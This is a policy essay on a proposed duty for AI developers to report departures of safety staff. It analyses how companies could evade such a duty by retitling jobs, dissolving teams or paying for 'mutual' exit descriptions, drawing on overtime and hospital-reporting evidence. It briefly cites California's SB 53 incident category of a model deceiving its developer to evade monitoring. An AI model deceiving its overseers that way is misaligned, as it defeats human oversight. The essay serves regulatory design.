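# How AI developers could evade a duty to report safety staff departures, and what such a duty could deter

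## What an exit-disclosure duty asks of an AI developer

An exit-disclosure duty legally requires an AI developer to file a report when a covered person leaves. It would mostly cover people who work on safety, such as researchers who test models for dangerous abilities or managers who sign off on risk assessments. The report could go to a regulator, the public or both. The duty falls on the company, so the company must file the report even if the person who left says nothing about leaving.

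One reason for such a duty is that the people who helped create a model are often the only ones able to identify its risks, as Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*. If one of them quits over a decision to release a model, a regulator has an obvious interest in hearing about it. Whether it does currently depends on the person leaving. Some leave quietly, and outsiders learn nothing. Others publish their reasons, as the Anthropic researcher Mrinank Sharma did in February 2026, in a week when Tech Brew's *One exit after another* counted at least four prominent departures from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

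Whether a filing duty would change this depends on how developers respond. A company might rename jobs, agree with the departing employee on a milder description of what happened, pick a convenient date, or publish its own account first. It might also stop hiring people who seem likely to resign in protest.

### The four choices in a trigger

The trigger is the set of conditions that make a report due. Its drafters must decide whose exit counts, what counts as an exit, when the deadline starts and what the report must contain.

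A company must report the departure of anyone in a covered role. The rule can define covered roles by job title or team name (a title test) or by the work the person did (a function test). Anyone with a staff list can apply a title test, but a function test requires someone to judge how the person spent their time. Both tests need a look-back period, so that the company must also report the departure of anyone who held a covered role within a set time before leaving. Without one, the rule would miss a researcher who moves off the safety team in May and resigns in June.

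An exit-disclosure duty is harder to apply to outside testers. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) describes researchers at independent evaluation organisations who test a developer's unreleased models under a partnership, without being its employees or contractors. They see much of what staff see but have no job at the developer to leave. The developer can end their access, and a drafter would have to decide whether that counts as an exit.

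An exit-disclosure duty must define which events trigger a report. Resignations and dismissals are clear cases, but lapsed fixed-term contracts and long paid leaves from which the person never returns are less clear. The duty must also settle whether moves inside the company count. Around the time of Sharma's resignation, Tech Brew relayed a report that OpenAI had dissolved its seven-person mission alignment team, whose leader, Joshua Achiam, took the new title of "chief futurist". He stayed at OpenAI, so a trigger that counted only the end of employment would have missed his change of role.

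*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, gives a developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it. A departure has no single date from which to count. Suppose a researcher gives notice on 1 March, stops work on 8 March and stays on the payroll until 31 May. A 15-day deadline would fall on 16 March, 23 March or 15 June, depending on which event starts it. If in April the company releases the model she objected to, a report would be due before the release only under the first two deadlines.

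**What the report must contain.** A minimal report gives only a role and a date. A fuller one could add the company's stated reason, any safety objection the person had raised in the past year, the terms of any exit agreement, and a leaver's statement, which is the departing person's own account filed with or beside the company's. Minimal reports are hard to falsify but give a regulator little information. Asking for a reason gets more information but also lets the company write "personal reasons". To control that, a drafter can add a company-response rule, which governs what the company may say about the departure or the leaver's statement, when it may say it, and what proof it must provide.

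### Cause-based and cause-neutral triggers

A disclosure duty can also have a cause-based trigger, which applies only to departures for stated reasons, such as a safety disagreement. The Health Care Quality Improvement Act of 1986 created a duty of this kind for US hospitals. A hospital must report a physician who gives up clinical privileges while the hospital is investigating the physician for possible incompetence or improper conduct, but not one who retires when no investigation is open.

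A cause-neutral trigger applies to every departure from a covered role, whatever the reason. US listed companies are subject to one for their top executives. When a chief executive retires, resigns or loses the job, the company must file a notice, Form 8-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), whether or not the executive quarreled with the board.

An invented developer shows what is at stake in the choice. It has 3,000 staff, and these are its figures for one year:

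| Group | Staff | Leave in the year | Leave over a safety objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety is the main work | 150, of whom 100 hold a safety title | 30 | 6 |
| Everyone else | 2,850 | 400 | 4 |
| Total | 3,000 | 430 | 10 |

None of these numbers is an estimate of any real company. They are there to make the arithmetic concrete.

A cause-based trigger that covered all staff would produce ten reports, all of interest, if the company sorted its 430 leavers honestly. That is a lot to assume, because people leave for several reasons at once and the company first decides which departures to report. A regulator who suspected a missing report would have to prove why somebody left.

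If a developer had to report every departure among its 150 safety staff, whatever the reason, it would file 30 reports. Six would involve a safety objection, and the other 24 would involve reasons such as better offers or family moves. The duty would miss the four objectors who worked elsewhere in the company, but a regulator could check the reports against payroll records without asking why anyone left. Extending the duty to all staff would cover those four but raise the total to 430 reports, of which about one in 43 would involve a safety objection.

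A duty to report every departure, whatever the cause, is therefore easier to check but produces more uninformative reports. That drawback looks small for safety staff, since someone could read 30 reports a year in an afternoon, but large if the duty covers the whole company.

### The law in late 2026

None of the laws and bills surveyed here, as they stood at the start of December 2026, imposes an exit-disclosure duty on AI developers. The existing reporting duties concern incidents. SB 53 requires developers to report an incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. In the EU, companies that signed the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI have between two and 15 days, depending on the harm. The resignation of half a safety team would not in itself meet any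 of the incident definitions that Kodama and Chen list.

Two federal proposals come somewhat closer to such a duty. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would require developers of the most capable models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside review, according to Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. S. 5601, a Senate bill from September, would require the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers to report their policies on staff vetting and insider threats and recertify them at least every 90 days, according to The Vanguard USA (2026), *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*. Neither account mentions a requirement to report staff departures.

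The law does protect staff who speak up. SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to retaliate against employees responsible for assessing or managing risk who report a specific and substantial danger to the California Attorney General, federal authorities or colleagues with power to act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The danger must be catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. An older California statute, Labor Code section 1102.5, protects every employee in the state who reports lawbreaking, including breaches of SB 53. Its main gap, according to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, is that it doesn't cover serious risks that involve no lawbreaking. In the EU, signatories of the Code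 promise not to retaliate. According to Kodama and Chen's timetable, employees with contracts under EU law have also had enforceable protection through the EU Whistleblowing Directive since August 2026.

The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would narrow the gap that LawAI describes. It would protect current and former employees and contractors of AI companies who disclose a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company broke no law. Gitau and colleagues object to the bill's condition that the company must have failed to respond appropriately to the danger, because an employer could cite almost any response as a defence.

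The Act was still pending in November 2026, after Grassley tried in late September to speed it through the Senate by unanimous consent (Legal 500, *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders*, 2026). In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had also offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The House passed its version of that bill on 22 July, while the Senate's stalled (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). Lawmakers were still circulating language for the final text at the end of November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), so it was still undecided whether the amendment would be included.

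Passing the Act would not create an exit-disclosure duty. Bullock and Arnold write that it "imposes no affirmative obligations" on companies, and a developer complies by not retaliating. Sayidali and colleagues object that the current bills help only after someone has spoken up. An exit-disclosure duty would give a regulator information earlier, without relying on anyone to come forward. Congress may yet consider something similar. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that the new Democratic majorities will push on frontier-model safety, though divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

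No such duty is known to be in force, so there is no record of an AI developer responding to one. The evidence on evasion comes from comparable duties on hospitals, listed companies and employers, and applying it to AI developers is an inference. Some of it may not apply. A hospital's report can damage the physician's career, so both have reason to avoid it. A report that a researcher left over a safety objection would mainly embarrass the company, and the researcher might want it filed. But AI developers often pay staff largely in shares that employees can sell only when the company arranges a sale. Sayidali and colleagues regard this as an unusual source of leverage, and hospitals have nothing quite like it.

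### When evasion pays

A developer has a reason to evade the duty when

F > E + p × S

where F is the cost of filing the report, E is the cost of evading, p is the chance of detection and S is the sanction. This is a bare version of the economic model of deterrence that goes back to Gary Becker's work on crime in the 1960s. It treats the company as a single calculator, which no company is, and it ignores the possibility that managers obey the law because it is the law. It is still useful for seeing which part of a rule does the work.

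F, the cost to a developer of reporting a departure, comes mainly from how people react to the report rather than from the paperwork. If the head of biological-risk testing quits two weeks before a release and the report is public, customers could ask questions, a regulator could request the test results, and the release could be delayed, at a cost of millions. If the same person leaves because her husband has found work in another city, F is perhaps an hour of a lawyer's time. A confidential filing to a regulator would also cost the company less than a public one.

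E varies with the method. Changing "safety researcher" to "research scientist" in a personnel database costs almost nothing, and one change can cover every later departure from that job. In a negotiated exit, the company and the leaver agree on the terms and description of the departure, often in return for money. This costs whatever the leaver will accept. OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements, which put vested equity at stake, suggest the sums can be large.

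The chance of detection, p, depends on what a regulator can check. Under a cause-neutral trigger, the regulator can find an unreported departure by checking the payroll for missing names. Under a cause-based trigger, it needs a witness, usually the leaver or a former colleague. The whistleblower laws would help here, because a colleague protected against retaliation is more likely to report that the company hid a departure.

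SB 53's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation is a reference point for S. Suppose that for one departure F is $2 million and E is $50,000, both invented figures. Evading would cost the developer at most $1.05 million even if detection were certain, so evasion pays at every value of p. Gitau and colleagues propose a penalty of up to 1% of worldwide annual revenue for retaliation under the federal Act. For a company with revenue of $5 billion, the maximum would be $50 million, and at that level evasion would stop paying once the chance of detection passed 3.9%. A real S would also include the embarrassment of getting caught, which could exceed the fine, so the $1 million case probably understates deterrence.

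Higher fines do not, however, deter evasion that stays within the rule. If the law defines covered staff by job title and the company renames a job early enough, no report is due. With no violation to detect, p × S drops out and the developer need only compare F with E. Preventing this requires a better definition of covered staff. The inequality also omits responses that involve no evasion, such as hiring fewer likely objectors, and chilling effects, where people avoid lawful and useful conduct, such as raising a concern, because of a rule's consequences.

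Finally, F varies between departures and is highest for those the duty is meant to reveal. At the invented developer, 24 of the 30 safety staff who leave in a year have no safety objection. F is almost zero for those 24, so the company files promptly and in full. It is tempted to evade the duty only for the other six. If it did so every time, it would still report 80% of its safety departures, and a regulator who looked only at that rate might well think the duty was working.

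## Changing job titles to keep staff outside the rule

Renaming safety researchers "research scientists" is the easiest way to reduce the number of staff an exit-disclosure duty covers, and it breaks no rule if the duty defines covered staff by job title. A developer could also break up its safety team, move the work to contractors, or give safety staff so much other work that safety is no longer their main job.

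### How each method works

A test based on job titles can miss safety staff even if no company changes a title, because AI developers have no common vocabulary for safety work. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that when a researcher resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about extinction, two colleagues publicly backed parts of what he had written. Evan Hubinger is the alignment science lead, and Samuel Marks leads the Cognitive Oversight team. Neither description contains the word "safety". A drafter can add "alignment" and "oversight" to the list of covered terms, but companies can still choose names that aren't on it.

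If a rule covers staff by team name, a developer can avoid it by breaking up the safety team. The former members may do the same work in other departments, but they no longer belong to a safety team. Breaking up the team can also weaken a function test, which covers staff by the work they do. A few months after moving to a product group, someone who used to test models full time may spend only a third of the week on testing.

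A rule that covers only employees leaves out contractors. But developers have good reasons to use outsiders for safety work, and are sometimes required to. Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice must have qualified independent evaluators test their new models, unless the models count as similarly safe or safer, as Kodama and Chen explain. A regulator therefore can't treat outside testing as suspicious in itself. A drafter can, however, extend covered roles to contractors who do safety work under the developer's direction, and count the end of their assignment as a departure.

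If a function test covers staff whose main work is safety, a company could give them token product duties to keep them outside the rule. This works best for people just above the threshold. If the threshold is half of a 40-hour week, a researcher who spends 22 hours on safety testing drops below it when the company moves three of those hours to product work. One who spends 36 hours would have to give up more than 16, so the product duties would no longer be token and the company would lose a good deal of safety research. Lowering the threshold to a fifth of the week would make the loss large in both cases, since the researcher on 22 hours would then have to give up more than 14.

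### Safety teams that OpenAI dissolved or merged

The clearest cases of developers reorganising safety teams between 2024 and 2026 are all at OpenAI. In May 2024 it dissolved its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people, and that October it dissolved its AGI Readiness team. In early 2026 it broke up Joshua Achiam's mission alignment team and moved the members elsewhere in the company, as Platformer first reported in *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. According to Stan's *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026), OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving that July as the company merged safety and research under a new vice-president.

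A report about OpenAI's preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models could cause catastrophes, followed a month later. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, relayed the claim that OpenAI had split the team's work among senior staff in separate teams. The Financial Times had reported that the company disbanded the team in July, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

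These cases suggest how quickly a list of team names would go out of date. They aren't evidence of evasion, since OpenAI had no filing duty to evade and companies reorganise for many reasons. But a rule from early 2024 that named OpenAI's safety teams would have needed several amendments by the summer of 2026. Someone would also have had to decide whether the preparedness team still existed, which a major newspaper and the company disagreed about. If the rule had listed "head of safety", it would have covered Heidecke's exit but perhaps not the exit of the executive who took over his responsibilities under a different title.

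### Retitling under US overtime law

The best evidence that employers change titles to escape a legal duty comes from overtime pay. The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 requires US employers to pay at least one and a half times the normal rate for hours beyond 40 a week, but it exempts some employees. To be exempt, an employee must receive a fixed salary of at least a set amount, which was $455 a week from 2004 until 2020, and do mainly executive, administrative or professional work. An executive, for instance, must mainly manage the business or one of its departments, supervise at least two people and have a say in hiring and firing.

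The law already has a test based on what employees do. The Code of Federal Regulations' section *Job titles insufficient* states that a title alone does not make an employee exempt, so on paper an employer gains nothing by calling a receptionist a manager. Similarly, the label a hospital puts on a restriction does not decide whether it must report the physician.

Cohen, Gurun and Ozel (2023), in *Too Many Managers*, looked for signs that employers used managerial titles to avoid paying overtime. They collected 450,025 US job advertisements from 2010 to 2018 that offered between $405 and $505 a week. Salaried posts with a managerial word in the title, such as "manager", "supervisor", "coordinator" or "director", made up 1.4% of advertisements in the pay band just below $455 and 6.9% in the band that starts at $455.

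Cohen and colleagues call this a 485% increase, but that figure seems to be the ratio expressed as a percentage. On the shares they give, managerial titles were about 4.9 times as common above the threshold as below it, an increase of roughly 390%. Their regression, which controls for pay, required education and experience, the employer and the year, gives a more cautious estimate of an 80% jump from a base of 1.9%. That estimate is a better guide to the threshold's effect, because better-paid jobs are more likely to have managerial titles anyway.

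To test whether something other than overtime could explain the jump, Cohen and colleagues checked places where a managerial title would not help an employer avoid overtime at $455. They found no significant increase at that threshold among hourly and daily paid staff, who fall outside the exemption whatever their title, or in Alaska, California, Connecticut, Maine and New York, which set their own thresholds. They also found no similar jump at $405 or $505, where nothing in the federal rule changes. Any other explanation would have to apply only to salaried jobs, only at $455 and only in states that use the federal threshold.

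Some of the titles also sounded fake, such as "director of first impressions" for a front-desk clerk, carpet shampoo manager and assistant bingo manager. Such titles were 139% more common just above the line, though that result rests on only 830 advertisements. Firms that advertised salaried managerial posts just above the line were also considerably more likely to have federal overtime violations on record.

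Someone who earns exactly $455 for a 40-hour week earns $11.375 an hour. Average overtime in the relevant industries was 3.6 hours a week. At one and a half times the hourly rate, over 52 weeks, the employer saves $3,194 a year by not paying for that overtime, or 13.5% of a $23,660 salary.

Cohen and colleagues estimate that employers nationwide avoid about $4 billion a year in overtime pay. This rough figure assumes that about 30% of managerial titles among lower-paid salaried staff exist to avoid overtime. The researchers compare it with the $226 million in back wages that the Department of Labor recovered through enforcement in 2019, or about six cents for every dollar avoided. Workers also recover some money through private lawsuits. In one, a court awarded $35 million to 1,424 store managers at Family Dollar, a discount chain. According to the suit, they worked 60 to 90 hours a week,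 mostly stocking shelves, running tills and unloading trucks, and spent only five to ten hours managing.

The function test in overtime law did little to stop retitling because hardly anyone outside the company can apply it. An outsider can check a salary, but has to rely on the employer's description to judge whether someone mainly manages, and the job title is often the only visible clue. The Department of Labor relied largely on complaints, which prompted about 80% of its cases in 2010 and 2011 and about 65% between 2012 and 2019. The study shows that many employers will retitle jobs despite a function test when a check is unlikely. It doesn't establish that such tests are useless, because it had no comparison group without one, and retitling might have been much more common there.

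The analogy is weak in one respect, because AI researchers have unusually strong bargaining power, while the employees in the study were mostly low-paid and easy to replace. Employers retitled more where workers had less power. *Firms Inflate Job Titles to Avoid Paying Workers Overtime*, a summary by NBER, the US research organisation that circulated the paper, reports that overtime-avoiding posts were 62% more likely in Florida, where employers had the most bargaining power on the study's index, than in Minnesota, where they had the least. Retitling was also rarer where workers were better educated and where more employers competed for them. On this evidence, AI researchers should be harder to retitle against their will.

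But safety researchers would have less reason to object to a new title than clerks who lose overtime pay when they become "managers". Becoming a "research scientist" would take nothing away from them, and some might prefer the broader title when applying for their next job.

An employer who retitles a clerk to avoid paying overtime saves money every week, but a developer who retitles a safety researcher benefits only if that person later leaves over something embarrassing. Developers also have some reason to keep safety titles, which help them reassure customers and recruit people who care about safety. But a single report on a controversial resignation could hurt a developer far more than paying one clerk's overtime would.

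Evasive title changes would be harder to spot under an exit-disclosure duty because it would have no equivalent of the $455 line, where Cohen and colleagues knew to look for a jump. Inspection would be easier, though, because an AI regulator would have only a handful of developers to watch and could inspect each one every year, whereas the Department of Labor polices most of the US economy.

### Sharma and Coxon under SB 53's definition

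California's SB 53 contains the closest thing to an existing function test for AI safety staff. The state's Labor Code section 1107 defines a covered employee as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". This definition determines who gets the law's special whistleblower protection and doesn't concern departures, but a drafter might well borrow it.

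The definition then depends on what a critical safety incident is. The statute lists four kinds:

- Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without authorisation, and this causes death, injury or property damage.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

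Two resignations from Anthropic in 2026 are useful for trying the definition out.

Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team until February. PC Gamer's headline was *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost*, while CNN described him as head of the Safeguards Research team. Anthropic told CNN that he was not the head of safety or in charge of broader safeguards at the company.

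The statement may simply have been an accurate correction, and it gave Anthropic no legal advantage because no exit-disclosure duty was in force. But if such a duty had applied only to someone with the title "head of safety", the same statement would have been sufficient reason not to report the departure.

Sharma was probably a covered employee under SB 53's wording. Someone who leads research on safeguards is plausibly addressing the risk of catastrophic harm, at least if the safeguards concern weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. But a company could dispute whether he was "responsible" for that work. He qualifies if the word means that the work was part of his job. If it means that he was accountable for the outcome, the company could argue that he studied safeguards while other people ran them, and a statement like the one to CNN would support this. A drafter could avoid the dispute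 by covering anyone "whose work includes" assessing or addressing these risks.

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation on 7 September. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) reports that he had been on the pretraining team. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data, before the developer refines its behaviour. Nolan writes that Coxon had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He left because he thought both companies were gambling with people's lives by racing to build AI that improves itself. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left two months before any of his equity would have vested and that his post had more than 115 million views.

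SB 53's definition would almost certainly exclude him. He worked on building models, and nothing in the accounts of his job suggests that he was responsible for assessing or managing their risks. To include him, a regulator would have to read "addressing risk" broadly enough to cover anyone who trains a model carefully. A test based on job titles would also fail, because Nolan's article calls him both an engineer and a researcher, and thousands of people in the industry could use either title.

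A report of Coxon's departure would have added little, because he made his reasons public. The gap matters when someone else on a pretraining team leaves for the same reasons without posting about them. Such people may be able to judge how fast a company is moving, perhaps better than a safety team that sees the model only when it is nearly finished.

California's legislators considered broader coverage. *SB 53* (2025), a July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a draft that protected employees of large developers generally, along with contractors. Coxon would have counted under that draft. It also directed the Attorney General, when updating the definition of a large developer, to aim for one that parties other than the developer could verify. That would be a sensible aim for covered roles too, but "responsible for assessing, managing,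 or addressing risk" doesn't meet it, because only the company knows who is responsible for what.

### Four coverage tests compared

Besides using a title test or a function test, a drafter could cover everyone with a certain kind of access (such as the ability to run, change or copy unreleased models) or cover the whole staff.

The invented developer from earlier has 3,000 staff. Of these, 150 do mainly safety work, and 100 of those 150 hold a safety title. Assume that the title holders leave and object at the same rates as the other 50. For the access test, suppose also that all 150 safety staff and 750 of the other 2,850 staff can reach unreleased models, and that those 750 leave and object at the same rates as the rest of the 2,850.

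| Test | Staff covered | Exits reported in a year | Exits over a safety objection | After half the safety titles change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 100 | 20 | 4 | 10 exits, 2 objectors |
| Function | 150 | 30 | 6 | No change, if someone checks the work |
| Access | 900 | About 135 | About 7 | No change |
| Whole staff | 3,000 | 430 | 10 | No change |

Under the title test, changing half the titles halves the number of reports. A company could evade the rule more effectively by changing the titles of staff it expected to object. If it changed titles only for the four title holders who later left over a safety objection, it would file 16 reports that year, none involving an objection. No company can predict resignations that well, but a manager usually has some idea of who is unhappy.

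The function test prevents evasion by renaming only if someone checks what staff actually do. The company classifies its staff first, and if it goes by title because that is what its personnel database records, it will report 20 exits instead of 30, and 10 once it has changed half the titles. The advantage over a title test is that these omissions are violations, which a regulator can punish. That advantage would be small if enforcement were as weak as it is for overtime rules.

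A duty that covers staff based on their access to unreleased models is hard to evade without disrupting their work. A developer can easily change a researcher's job title, but it can't take away access she needs to do her job. Developers should also already have records of who has access, because they would struggle to meet existing security requirements without them. As Kodama and Chen describe, SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer, including by insiders, and signatories of the EU Code must guard against insider threats. The test would automatically cover contractors, and almost certainly Coxon, since pretraining staff work on unreleased models.

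The access test has gaps too. A manager who approves risk assessments or a policy specialist who writes them may never work directly with a model, so a drafter would have to add such roles by function. A developer might also argue that staff who use an unreleased model through an internal chat window don't have "access" in the sense the rule intends. Only about one report in 19 would involve a safety objection, compared with one in five under the title or function test. The one-in-19 figure is probably too low. If people who build models are more likely to object than people in sales or accounting, all four objectors outside the safety staff might be among the 750 people the access test covers, in which case it would cover all ten objectors.

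If the duty covered all staff, a developer couldn't avoid reporting departures by changing job titles or reassigning people, at least among employees. But it would also produce the many uninformative reports noted earlier. If they contained no more than "research scientist, left 4 May", a regulator couldn't pick out the ten that matter.

A function test alongside an access test looks like the best of these options for covering the people the duty is meant for. Neither test is easy for outsiders to apply, so the drafter also needs a way to make the company commit to its classifications.

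### A dated register and a look-back period

One way to guard against retitling is to have the developer send the regulator a quarterly register of everyone in a covered role, with each person's title, team, start date in the role and a sentence or two about their work. The developer would also have to list everyone removed since the last filing and explain what had changed about their work. The regulator would keep the register confidential, since a list of a developer's safety staff would interest recruiters and foreign intelligence services.

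The main benefit of a register is that the company has to decide whether a person is in a covered role before it knows who will leave or why. Without one, it decides after the person has resigned, when it knows how awkward a report would be.

Developers in California may have done half the work already. SB 53 requires them to give every covered employee a clear notice of their rights, which they can't do without working out who the covered employees are. (A company could avoid the question by sending the notice to everybody.)

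Suppose the invented developer renames half its safety titles on 1 July. Under a test based only on titles, the number of reports would fall, and a regulator might conclude that fewer people were leaving. With a register, the next filing would omit 50 people who still work for the company, and the regulator could ask what changed. If only their titles changed, and the rule defines safety staff by function, all 50 would be restored to the register.

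With a look-back period of, say, twelve months, the developer would still file 20 reports in the first year after the change, even under a title test, and four of them would be about objectors. In the second year it would file ten, including two about objectors. A look-back period therefore works well against changing the title of a person who is about to resign, but it only delays the effect of renaming a job permanently. It also helps with reorganisations, because members of a dissolved team would stay reportable for a year wherever they moved within the company. That would give the regulator time to find out whether their work had really changed.

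Neither device covers people who never appear on the register. A developer could keep every current name on it and hire all replacements as "research scientists". At the invented developer, a fifth of the safety staff leave each year. If it listed all 150 at the start and none of their replacements, about 77 names would remain after three years. The register would have shrunk by about half, and the developer would not have had to explain any removals.

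A regulator would need evidence from outside the register to catch this. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the Department of Labor could use job advertisements as a cheap way to pick targets for investigation, and the same method might work here. If a developer advertises for someone to test models for biological risks, somebody should appear on the register a few months later. The regulator could also compare the register with the names on published safety reports. Staff could help too, if each of them can see whether they are on the register and ask the regulator to correct it, although someone who doesn't mind being left off won't ask.

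Access records would make random checks much more effective. Suppose the developer has left 50 of its 150 safety staff off the register, and an inspector interviews 40 randomly chosen unregistered people about their work. The chance of finding at least one omission is about 50% if the 40 are drawn from all 2,900 unregistered staff, and about 92% if they are drawn only from the 800 with access to unreleased models. This optimistically assumes that an interview reveals what a person really does, but both figures are far above the 3.9% chance of detection at which a $50 million fine made it unprofitable to hide one $2 million departure. The comparison holds only if the fine applies to leaving a person off the register, not just to failing to report that person's departure.

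## Recording a contested departure as mutual

A developer that can't keep someone out of a covered role can still try to agree with that person on what the report will say. Suppose the head of biological-risk testing objects to a release, loses the argument and decides to leave. The company doesn't want a report that links her departure to safety. She may want money, unvested shares or a good reference. Both can get what they want by signing an agreement that calls the departure mutual.

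A company might estimate how much an honest report would harm it, then offer the departing safety employee a severance package. In return, she drops any legal claims, promises not to criticise the company and accepts a neutral description of her departure, such as "left to pursue other opportunities". She weighs the package against the value of having her objection on file. If she accepts, the company reports the neutral description, or reports nothing if the duty applies only to departures over safety. The regulator takes no part in the negotiation but loses out, because it never learns about her objection.

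In the earlier example, an honest report would cost the company $2 million. If the departing employee would accept $300,000 to keep her objection off the record, any payment between those amounts leaves both of them better off. Splitting the gain evenly would give her $1.15 million. The deal also makes evasion harder to detect, since the person best placed to expose it has promised not to.

The deal fails if she wants more than $2 million, or if no sum would persuade her. People who resign in protest may well feel that way, so the deal is more likely to work on someone who has serious doubts but needs the money. Without an agreement, the two sides may contradict each other in public. When OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October 2026, it accused them of mishandling sensitive information and they called that a pretext, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees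 question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The headline of CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) used "parts ways", which could also describe a friendly departure.

### Hospitals and the National Practitioner Data Bank

The best evidence on such bargains comes from US hospitals. A hospital with doubts about a surgeon could once let him resign quietly and find work at another hospital that knew nothing of the problem. Congress passed the Health Care Quality Improvement Act of 1986 partly to stop this. The Act created the National Practitioner Data Bank (NPDB), a federal database that opened in September 1990. Hospitals must search it when a doctor applies for clinical privileges (permission to treat patients there) and every two years afterwards. The public can't look up individual doctors.

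A hospital must file a report if it restricts a doctor's privileges for more than 30 days because of concerns about competence or conduct. The duty to report resignations during an investigation also covers doctors who give up privileges in return for the hospital not investigating. Levine and Wolfe's *Hospitals Drop the Ball on Physician Oversight* quotes a House committee's explanation that the rule on resignations was meant to prevent "plea bargains", which might suit the hospital and the doctor but put future patients at risk.

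Hospitals reported far fewer doctors than forecast. The Public Health Service had expected 5,000 reports a year and the American Medical Association 10,000, but the average from 1990 to 2007 was 650. The annual number fell from 830 in 1991 to 532 in 2006. By the end of 2007, 49% of registered hospitals (2,845 of 5,823) had never reported a doctor. Levine and Wolfe wrote for Public Citizen, a consumer group that wanted stricter oversight, but these counts come from government data.

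Becker's Hospital Review reports that roughly 45% of hospitals had never filed such a report in the data bank's first 33 years, to about 2023. That is a fall of only four percentage points in some 16 years, even though a single report permanently removes a hospital from this group. Closures and mergers also affect the number.

Some hospitals admitted to changing how they disciplined doctors. In a federally funded study of 144 rural hospitals in the Pacific Northwest, a fifth said that since the data bank opened they had made more use of measures that avoid a report:

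- 13% monitored doctors more.
- 12% required extra training instead of restricting privileges.
- 7% had doctors resign or give up privileges voluntarily.
- 5% imposed penalties shorter than 31 days.

Not all of this is evasion, because extra training may be the right response to a minor problem. But it is hard to explain why a hospital would suspend a doctor for 30 days instead of 45, except to avoid reporting it. A member of a state medical board also told Levine and Wolfe in 2009 that hospitals were giving doctors leaves of absence instead of suspensions, and writing their bylaws so that they didn't have to report.

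The forecasts may have been too high, so the gap between 650 reports and 5,000 doesn't measure how many reports hospitals evaded. The American Medical Association based its figure on a count of disciplinary actions at a group of hospitals, and that count may have included penalties too light to report.

Hospitals may also have disciplined few doctors. At Redding Medical Center in California, two heart specialists performed unnecessary procedures on more than 600 patients between 1995 and 2002, according to a study that Levine and Wolfe cite. The hospital earned a lot from their work and didn't discipline them, so it had no restriction to report. In a 1999 study of 4,743 hospitals, researchers attributed the low counts mainly to hospitals failing to identify poor doctors and using penalties too light to report, but they said the data couldn't settle the question. An exit-disclosure duty would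 avoid part of this problem, because an employee can resign whether or not the employer acts.

Hospitals risked little by not reporting. The main sanction is a three-year loss of legal protection against lawsuits over peer review, in which doctors assess their colleagues' work. Before imposing it, the government must find a pattern of missing reports and give the hospital a chance to correct the problem. By November 2008, 18 years after the data bank opened, no hospital had lost its protection. In the earlier inequality for when evasion is worthwhile, S was large on paper, but p × S was close to zero.

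State penalties seem to have helped a little. Many states have their own reporting laws for hospitals, and a University of Washington study compared hospitals in states with strong penalties for breaking these laws to hospitals in states with none. After adjusting for differences between hospitals, it found that those in the strict states were 40% more likely to have reported a doctor to the federal data bank over five years. For typical mid-sized urban hospitals, this meant 11 more reports per 100 hospitals over that period. The strict states may also have differed in ways the study didn't measure.

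Hospitals were still letting doctors resign without reporting them long after these studies. In 2022 Providence Health & Services, a hospital group in the Northwest, agreed to pay $22.7 million to settle allegations that two of its surgeons had performed unnecessary operations. According to *Hospitals Underreport to NPDB, Creating Doubt* (2022), the group admitted that it had put the surgeons on leave in 2017 and 2018, let both resign and reported neither. The payment settled claims about the operations, so it doesn't show that failing to report had become expensive.

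### Stricter rules on resignations

The data bank's administrators have responded by reading the law broadly in their guidebook, which they reissued in 2015 and updated in October 2018. The current chapter, NPDB's *Reporting Adverse Clinical Privileges Actions*, defines an investigation as running from the start of an inquiry until the hospital takes a final decision or formally drops the matter. Routine reviews that apply to every doctor don't count, and a hospital can't narrow the definition in its bylaws. If an investigation is open, the hospital must report a resignation even if the doctor leaves for personal reasons or doesn't know about the inquiry.

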